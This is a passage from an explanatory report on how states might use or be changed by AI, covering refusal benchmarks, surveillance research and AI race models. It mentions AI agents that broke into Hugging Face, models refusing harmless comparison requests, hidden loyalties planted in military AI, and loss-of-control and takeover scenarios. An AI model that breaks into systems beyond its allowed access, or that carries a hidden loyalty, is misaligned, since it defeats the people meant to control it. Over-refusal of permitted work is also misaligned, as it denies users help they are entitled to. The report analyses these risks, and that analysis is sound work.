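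Current models do not reliably refuse even simpler requests for power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests to help users gain power by taking it from somebody else. On average, the models refused 23.6% of these requests, and 41.3% when a whole society would lose power. They also refused 20.3% of comparison requests that would not have shifted power, so some of the refusals may reflect general caution.

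PowerBench was not a test of coups, since its requests named no illegal methods and its settings included workplaces and fiction as well as government. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A good model should not refuse every request, because some ways of taking power from others are legitimate, such as winning an election. The differences between models are more worrying, because their average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% and a plotter could choose the most compliant one.

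Better training would not close gaps in the law. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, accepts that clever AI will be good at finding loopholes, and that law-following AI cannot be relied on to avoid them because using a loophole is legal by definition. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that does not transfer easily to AI.

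A government can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. AI systems that worked as officials and followed the law would have had to carry out much of what the regime did next, unless they judged the vote invalid because the government had arrested Communist deputies and stormtroopers had intimidated others. Few governments would want to buy AI that judges whether their laws are valid.

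Someone therefore has to decide how AI should interpret disputed laws. Forethought considers three possibilities and finds a danger in each. If AI guessed what a law's authors had meant, those authors would have too much power. If it always deferred to a court, the judges could stage a coup themselves. If it relied on its own reading, it might accept a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought recommends testing AI on a huge number of difficult cases before anyone deploys it, but a government that controlled the tests could decide which answers were correct.

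### Several suppliers and outside audits

Buying military AI from several developers would make it harder for one of them to plant a hidden loyalty throughout an army. If each developer has a 5% chance of being compromised, an army that relies on one developer has a 5% chance of being entirely compromised. With three independent developers, that chance falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. Using several developers therefore helps only if the uncompromised part of the army can stop the rest.

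The suppliers may also be less independent than they look. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei warns that AI developers use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways. And if the government writes the specifications, it can require every system to put the president's orders first. Three companies would then openly deliver systems with the same dangerous loyalty, and any company that objected could lose its contract.

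Auditors might expose such an instruction, but only if they could see it and report it. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, notes that national security agencies do most of their AI work in classified settings. A government could therefore choose the auditors and keep their findings secret. The findings might still get out, since officials leak and rival agencies quarrel, but Miller Center's *Losing public law values* suggests that AI may weaken both checks.

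Audits can continue after they have stopped restraining anyone. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists "symbolic safeguards" among six characteristics of authoritarianism that AI systems can strengthen. It also finds that the features of AI systems that enable authoritarianism, including gaps in oversight, do not correspond closely to whether a country is a democracy. These features do not always require advanced AI. A government therefore cannot assume that its audits work just because it is democratic.

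### Approval by the legislature

Because no law can anticipate every choice that goes into an AI system, O'Keefe wants Congress to approve particular systems as well as write general rules. Congress would ban AI by default from a list of sensitive government activities, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the United States. To use AI for any of these, the president would have to tell Congress how the system works, who may use it and how it performed in tests. Congress could then demand changes before passing a law to permit the system. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

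O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm department heads. The Senate cannot interview every civil servant, so it concentrates on the people at the top. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

The obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. In response, O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office of technical experts, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. Gridlock would at least favour caution, since a system that Congress could not agree on would remain banned, but the government might also have to do without useful AI.

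The safeguard would be much weaker if the president's party controlled Congress and did what the president wanted. Even an independent Congress would depend on the Justice Department to prosecute officials who broke the ban, and the president appoints the department's leaders and can pardon federal crimes. O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test AI without approval, so a president might also call a system already in use a test. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting could prevent this.

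Withdrawing approval could be harder than giving it. Congress would normally have to pass another law, which the president could veto, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. O'Keefe suggests putting an expiry date on approval for especially risky systems, so that the president would have to persuade Congress to renew it. But if AI had already replaced the officials who would have enforced the expiry date, a president who ignored it might meet little resistance inside the government.

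## What governments have done with AI surveillance so far

Chinese police have been buying facial recognition for more than a decade, and researchers have used these purchases to test whether the technology makes repression effective.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined three sets of records. The first was a database of news reports, which yielded 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats. The second was government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition firms. In one of these contracts, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The third was official software registrations, which showed what the industry's 7,837 firms produced.

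The economists first tested whether unrest leads police to buy more facial recognition. They compared prefectures, local government areas usually centred on a city. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. An economic slump might have caused both, so they also ran the test using only unrest they could predict from the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local weather helped determine whether people elsewhere joined them. The effect of this weather-driven unrest on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

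It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather favoured protest. The rise was a quarter smaller where past police purchases of facial recognition were one standard deviation higher. Combining facial recognition with high-resolution cameras cut the rise by about half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

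The estimate of a quarter is imprecise: the published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to about half. Prefectures that bought a lot of facial recognition might also have had more capable officials, who would have calmed protests anyway. But AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference to unrest, which counts against this explanation. Censorship could also make heavily policed places look calmer than they were. But the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

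Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, and events after the period they studied support their caution. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Surveillance of phone data helped police track down and punish participants, but the government still had to make a concession, and within weeks it had dropped most of the restrictions.

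The suppliers also benefited. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a facial-recognition firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including about five for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts give firms data, such as street video, for training better systems. Firms with contracts from other public bodies in similar places increased their software output less. Allowing for the size of the firm and its contract reduced that difference to about four products, and in one version of the analysis it was no longer statistically clear. If police contracts do have this effect, governments that buy AI to control protests also help fund improvements in the technology they can use against later protests.

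### From buying off opponents to arresting them

Dictators often do not know who their opponents are, because people who hate the government have good reason to hide it. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that this ignorance makes dictators more generous. If the police cannot tell a determined opponent from someone who merely grumbles, the government can spend money on welfare for everyone. The grumblers then stay at home, and the opponents have no crowd to lead. Surveillance makes it cheaper to find and arrest those opponents, which is one way technology could lower the cost of repression relative to concessions.

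Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that Chinese counties received at different times. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. It connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone blacklisted for taking complaints to higher authorities booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

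Xu compared changes in the counties that had each system with changes in those that did not.

| Outcome | Phase | Difference in counties with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | First | About 4% to 12% higher |
| Political prisoners | Second | About 0.1 more per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | Second | 2.4% lower |
| Grain production | Second | 4.7% lower |
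| Welfare centres and school pupils | Second | No clear difference |

The rise in political prisoners is large in percentage terms but starts from a very low base, so it comes to about 63 extra prisoners a year across all 660 pilot counties. Xu's list of prisoners, which draws on the work of human rights groups, probably misses many people. Even 63 arrests could prevent a great deal of protest if those arrested would have organised it.

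By 2017 the pilot counties held no more political prisoners, on average, than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras, but the data cannot show which. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had worked so well that fewer arrests were needed, and the second that it was losing its effect.

The best evidence for a move away from buying people off comes from the first phase. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the system. Education spending also lagged, but that shortfall was smaller and statistically unclear. Together, the shortfalls were about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so counties had not simply moved money from one budget to the other. The harvest figures, which Xu uses as a proxy for government support to farmers, are weaker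 evidence because a county that received street cameras might also have been losing farmland to a growing city.

Little of this surveillance used AI. The first phase used databases and card scanners, and the police added facial recognition to the street cameras only later. Xu studied what a government does once it can identify its opponents, so the results would apply to AI if AI makes identification easier.

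### Selling surveillance abroad

Other governments can buy similar tools. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and news reports. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms 215. Among the hundred largest economies, autocracies and weak democracies made more deals with Chinese firms (an average of 2.2 per country, compared with 0.8 with American firms), while strong democracies made more with American firms (2.4, compared with 1.6 with Chinese firms).

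Researchers found that China sold surveillance AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Its exports of other advanced technology showed no such bias, which suggests that China wasn't just selling these countries more of everything. American exports showed no such bias either.

These governments were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest at home, and the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. That does not show that the technology caused the decline. A government frightened by protests might both buy cameras and harass the opposition, and it could harass the opposition without the cameras. Beraja and colleagues found no such decline in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems.

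Strong democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, averaging 18.2 deals each from all suppliers, compared with 8.5 for the rest. They also tend to be richer, but the figures show that owning the technology is a poor guide to how a government will use it.

### What language models add

The Chinese state has begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to analyse what people write, which can reveal opinions that a face-recognition camera cannot. *The Party's AI* (2025), by ASPI, an Australian think tank partly funded by the country's defence department, reports that the Communist Party uses these models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. According to a summary quoted in Schneier's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025), the report focuses on the four areas where the Party expanded its use of advanced AI fastest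 between 2023 and 2025.

ASPI also tested Chinese models on 200 images likely to trigger censorship. It found controls at several layers of the systems, so the censorship covers images as well as text. It reports that the Chinese government is introducing AI throughout the criminal justice system, from policing to the courts.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset with 133,000 examples of content for a language model to flag. One was an old idiom about monkeys scattering when their tree falls, which people use to hint that the powerful will lose their followers. A keyword filter would miss such a hint unless someone had added the phrase to its list. Later that year, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for surveillance software. The software would compare transport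 bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. AI made the proposal easier to write, but the Golden Shield Project had tracked petitioners in much the same way twenty years earlier.

The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, supported ASPI's work, as the foundation disclosed in *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025). ASPI has also used its findings in a policy argument. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, criticizes a common definition of AI safety for leaving out abuse by governments, much as Mises Wire did from a libertarian standpoint. Neither the funding nor the argument makes the findings wrong. The evidence on language models covers what Chinese agencies are building and using. Beraja and colleagues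 measured the effect of facial recognition on protest, but nobody has yet done the same for language models.

### How "relevant" came to mean everything

Patel treats the National Security Agency's collection of American phone records as a warning that officials can make a legal limit meaningless. The programme recorded which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. Analysts started with a suspect's number and could follow its contacts for up to three steps. If every number had 100 contacts, they could reach up to a million numbers.

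Government lawyers argued that everybody's records were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation under the Patriot Act because analysts could find a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching them all. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually heard only the government's side, accepted this reading, under which almost any record is relevant.

In May 2015, a US federal appeals court rejected the government's legal argument for the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme. The next month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection that November. After that, phone companies kept the records, and the agency had to request those connected to particular suspects.

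The government gave up little of proven value. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The narrower replacement cost about $100 million over four years and produced one significant investigation before the NSA shut it down in 2019. A programme with so few results has few defenders, but Congress might find it harder to give up such records if AI made them much more useful.

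### Data that the government can buy

The USA Freedom Act limits what agencies can demand from phone companies but does not stop them from buying data. Many phone apps record where their users go. The apps' owners sell this information to advertisers and data brokers, and some brokers sell it to the government. Government lawyers have argued that the Supreme Court's *Carpenter* decision on phone-location records does not apply to data that anyone can buy.

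The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. In January 2024, Wyden released letters confirming that the National Security Agency bought records of Americans' internet use. Advisers to the director of national intelligence had warned in a report, declassified in 2023, that purchased data could expose people to blackmail, stalking and harassment. The House of Representatives voted in April 2024 to require a warrant or similar court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

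When an agency buys personal data from a broker, no judge has to approve the purchase. The broker sells willingly, so it has no reason to challenge the purchase in court. The people in the data have no say, and most do not know about the sale.

### Immigration and policing in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent American examples come from immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps it choose whom to deport and track who has left. The same year, the news site 404 Media reported that ICE was buying access to a tool that uses location data from hundreds of millions of phones.

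ICE officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had given two wrong names for the same woman. According to an internal document the site had obtained earlier, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years. The app inevitably affects citizens too, because officers use it to find out who someone is.

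A State Department programme comes closer to the political uses people fear. In March 2025 Axios reported that the department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, and then cancel visas. A student who criticises Israel cannot know which posts the software will flag, and may decide to post nothing.

London's Metropolitan Police scan passing faces and compare them with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, they reported scanning more than three million faces and making 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. Eight of those ten alerts involved Black people. The low error rate suggests the technology can work well for a narrow task, but it does not settle whether the police should scan millions of people who are not wanted for anything.

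### A thousand targets among 330 million people

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a government screens 330 million people for 1,000 who are planning an attack, using a system that detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 1,000 | 990 |
| Everyone else | 329,999,000 | About 330,000 |
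| Total | 330,000,000 | About 331,000 |

Only 0.3% of the people flagged are targets. Investigators would have to look into about 334 people to find one, and if they treated a flag as evidence of guilt, they would nearly always be wrong.

The screening still narrows the search from 330 million people to 331,000. A second test with the same accuracy would leave about 980 targets and 330 innocent people, so three-quarters of those flagged twice would be targets. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both flag people who buy fertiliser, for example, a farmer flagged by the first will probably be flagged by the second.

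The type of task also matters. The London police's systems look for people whose photographs the police already have, which is much easier than identifying someone who might commit a crime. At the false-alert rate the London police reported, screening 330 million people once would produce only about 1,050 false alarms, but screening them daily would produce some 380,000 a year.

Now suppose the government wants to frighten its critics, and the 1,000 targets are people who organise protests. It arrests all 331,000 people flagged, nearly all of them innocent. An organiser still faces a 99% chance of arrest, while someone who stays out of politics faces a 0.1% chance. Organising a protest therefore makes arrest 990 times as likely, which is a powerful reason not to do it. If the government instead arrested 331,000 people at random, everyone would face the same 0.1% risk, and staying out of politics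 would not reduce it.

A system that would be useless as evidence in court could still be very effective at deterring protest. An investigator needs to know how many of the people flagged are guilty, but a potential protester cares about how much protesting raises the risk of arrest. This fits research Xu cites, which found that targeted repression deters people better than random repression. Mistakes can still hurt a repressive government, because the families and friends of 330,000 innocent prisoners might turn against it. The government could reduce that danger with milder punishments, such as police visits or travel bans.

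### From cameras to transformative AI

The Chinese systems changed police work but still needed officers. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But in Xu's earlier data, surveillance was associated with higher security spending. People still had to make the arrests in both cases, so no existing study can show what a government would do if machines carried out every order and no officer could refuse.

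The estimated one-quarter reduction came from facial recognition systems in a country that already had strong police and weak courts, so it would be a mistake to assume that more capable AI will simply increase it. AI that could read every message and investigate every suspect would remove the shortage of staff that has limited surveillance until now. But protesters could use AI too, and some decisions would remain hard to predict. For example, someone who decides to join a protest after hearing that the police have arrested a friend may have written nothing beforehand that would help predict that decision.

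Present surveillance provides even less evidence about loss of control. A face-matching system does one narrow task and makes no plans, so Chinese police keeping control of theirs is no evidence that they could control AI agents that run investigations by themselves. A government that replaced its detectives with such agents would be giving the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face access to its police files.

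## Whether states make AI development itself less safe

Governments could make AI more dangerous without using it against anyone. A government that fears a foreign rival may urge its AI developers to work faster and excuse them from safety rules. Part of the risk of losing control of AI would then come from rivalry between states. But companies also compete with each other, so blaming states requires evidence that they make the race worse than it would otherwise be.

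### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
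| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with skimping on safety |

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as planned with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − e. After a disaster, everyone gets 0.

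Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, but only in the half of cases where this team wins, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from the cut. The other team can make the same calculation, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

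The chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25.

In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is total safety. Five equally hostile teams would choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would take every precaution.

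Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster with two teams and µ = 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, without being overtaken. The chance of disaster is therefore highest when the race is close. At full enmity, it is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 40% with a lead of 0.6.

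Adding teams usually raises the danger, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The model doesn't require the teams to be states, and two companies with the same enmity would behave in the same way. The best reason to think states are worse is that their enmity is probably higher. A company that loses the race can buy the winner's product, while a government may fear that losing would end its independence. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe a team that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory.

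*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally. A developer whose mistakes mainly hurt other people would take even less care. But some safety work makes AI more useful to customers, and a developer has no reason to skimp on that.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US develop AI as capable as people through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters of racing other states to develop advanced AI usually assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that, if it is true, racing is self-defeating.

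They think the race could start a war before anyone won it. Nuclear powers deter attacks because they can retaliate, so a project that might take away this ability would threaten China and Russia even before it was finished. Either country might attack its data centres or chip factories first. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the electricity and chips it used would probably reveal it. Its rivals might also hold back if they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for caution.

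Even if nobody attacked the winner, it might lose control of its system. Katzke and Futerman argue that slow progress would let rivals keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability. Such a leap would also leave the least time to check whether control methods still worked. If the system did obey, whoever ran it could use it against their own country's democracy.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

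| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their paper has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which contradicts their explanation, because holding back would then be best whatever the rival did.

With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that B will too. That threshold is low, but it depends on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, which is only an illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3, A would need to be more than 50% confident that B would hold back. If it were worth less than the 2 that a lone racer gets, A would always race, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

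*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the prize for coming first is big enough, players will race no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. For example, a state might expect its rival to launch a system with a 10% chance of destroying both countries, and be able to launch an equally risky one first. The chance of destruction is 10% either way, so only the prize affects the state's decision.

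Katzke and Futerman give an example that also favours racing. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares most about its own survival will choose the 10% risk. But this example leaves out the risk of war and the threat to democracy at home. If those added more than ten percentage points to the risk of building, holding back would be safer even without an agreement. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement reduced the 20% to 5%.

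The 20% may also depend on what the United States does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. So the case for racing is strongest if the rival has already decided to race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

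Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack and survive. If one state tried to dominate through AI, the others would sabotage its project. They might begin with spying, then disrupt its training runs, and finally bomb its data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to race. Unlike an agreement to hold back, this doesn't require governments to trust each other.

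Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects requires states to know when to act. A nuclear missile launch is fairly easy to detect, but satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a better chatbot or a system that will design its own successors. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the proposal needed changes before it could meet the conditions for deterrence. If a government had a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to win, it would have about a 40% chance of making that mistake at least once in ten years. The threat of sabotage would also give every state a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground.

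*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a state that wanted to stop a rival's project would have a reason to interfere there.

Even successful deterrence would only delay superintelligence. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Sabotage between states would not make such a system easier to control.

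### Dropping safety rules to stay ahead

Governments can also speed up a race by removing rules. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that they gain very little by doing so. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country that removes safety rules gives up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. Abiri adds that clear rules can help companies innovate, and that deregulation can weaken national security by making dangerous tools easier to get.

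Critics can answer that even a short lead might be decisive if AI speeds up AI research, as Forethought expects. A leader might also keep its lead longer if it stopped rivals from stealing or copying its models.

This answer makes sense only if progress is about to become very fast. If progress stays gradual, a country loses little by falling three months behind, and Abiri is right that it can accept the rules. So the people with the best reason to deregulate are those who expect a sudden leap, which is when Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is most likely.

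### Accidents in secret state projects

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet germ-weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machines without it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

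The Soviet Union kept racing to build germ weapons after the United States had ended its own programme in 1969 and both countries had joined a treaty banning them. The two countries faced a trust dilemma, and the treaty gave them no way to build trust because it provided for no inspections. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating.

Democracies have cut corners in secret too. In the 1950s Britain wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could prevent it. Engineers at Windscale, in north-west England, altered the cartridges in their reactors to produce more bomb material, which reduced the safety margin. One reactor caught fire in October 1957, and the authorities had to destroy milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Filters on the chimneys caught much of the radioactive dust. They were there only because the physicist John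 Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction, and his colleagues had called them "Cockcroft's Folly". The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared that the full report on the fire would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States, so he withheld it, and it came out thirty years later.

The response was very different when a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted five days before the Sverdlovsk leak. The company at first played down the danger, but reporters and regulators soon arrived. A presidential commission published its findings within seven months, so other operators could learn from them.

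These cases are better evidence about secrecy than about whether states or companies are more careful. States did much of the most dangerous work, so they had more chances to cause this kind of disaster. Private ownership doesn't guarantee safety either. In 1984 a gas leak killed thousands of people at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that the American company Union Carbide controlled. But rivalry between states gives governments a reason for secrecy. Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing faults and others from learning from them, and it would do the same in an AI project.

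### Companies race without being told to

AI developers were racing each other before governments took much interest. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year with several others. In 2023 Microsoft hurried a chatbot into its Bing search engine to challenge Google, then limited the length of conversations after the bot sent some users threats and declarations of love. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date.

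Companies are racing to develop AI without any government having ordered them to, so peace between America and China would not end the race. But rivalry between states makes governments less willing to restrain their companies. A company that spends three extra months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government could require both companies to do the tests, so that neither would fall behind the other. But if it fears that a foreign company will overtake them both, it has a reason not to impose the requirement.

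### "The risk of not being first is high"

In 2026, President Trump resisted tighter AI rules, saying that a slowdown might help Chinese firms and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Law enforcement may work against a hacker, but it cannot arrest a misaligned system or deter it with the threat of prison.

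On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only machines that surpass people. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers.

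There is a good argument behind this. If China will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does, American restraint won't prevent the danger and may leave the strongest systems with a government that has few checks on its power. The race model also supports Clayton, since a leader that is far ahead can be more careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American labs at the frontier offer the best defence against attacks that use Chinese AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But he weakened this argument by claiming that every AI-based attack came from Chinese models, when OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier.

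A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to take more care. Suppose a company is six months ahead and needs four more months of tests. It can do the tests and still finish first, but not if its government insists that the lead must never shrink. Bessent put the aim as "We must stay ahead", which leaves open how far ahead is enough.

Measures that widen the lead can also increase enmity. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it has allowed some sales under licence. If these restrictions raised America's lead in the race model from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

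Governments can also be wrong about their rivals. The Manhattan Project began as a race to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. By the end of 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on grounds of conscience.

Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, which makes the report due around the beginning of February 2027. It had not appeared by early December. The Justice Department has set up a related task force to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that this task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome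 regulation".

The administration has taken some steps on safety. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to monitor whether their models enter other computer systems unexpectedly. Companies can do both without slowing down much. The policy will face a harder test when an audit finds a problem and the government has to decide whether to support a delay.

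### Talks with China

The United States has also begun to talk with China about AI, even as it competes with it. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). Before a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

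Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new agreement covers much more, but without a written statement it is harder to hold either government to it. Disputes over AI chips continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

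After the summit, Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". If Chinese officials believe the second remark, they have less reason to expect American restraint, and in a trust dilemma that makes them less likely to show restraint themselves.

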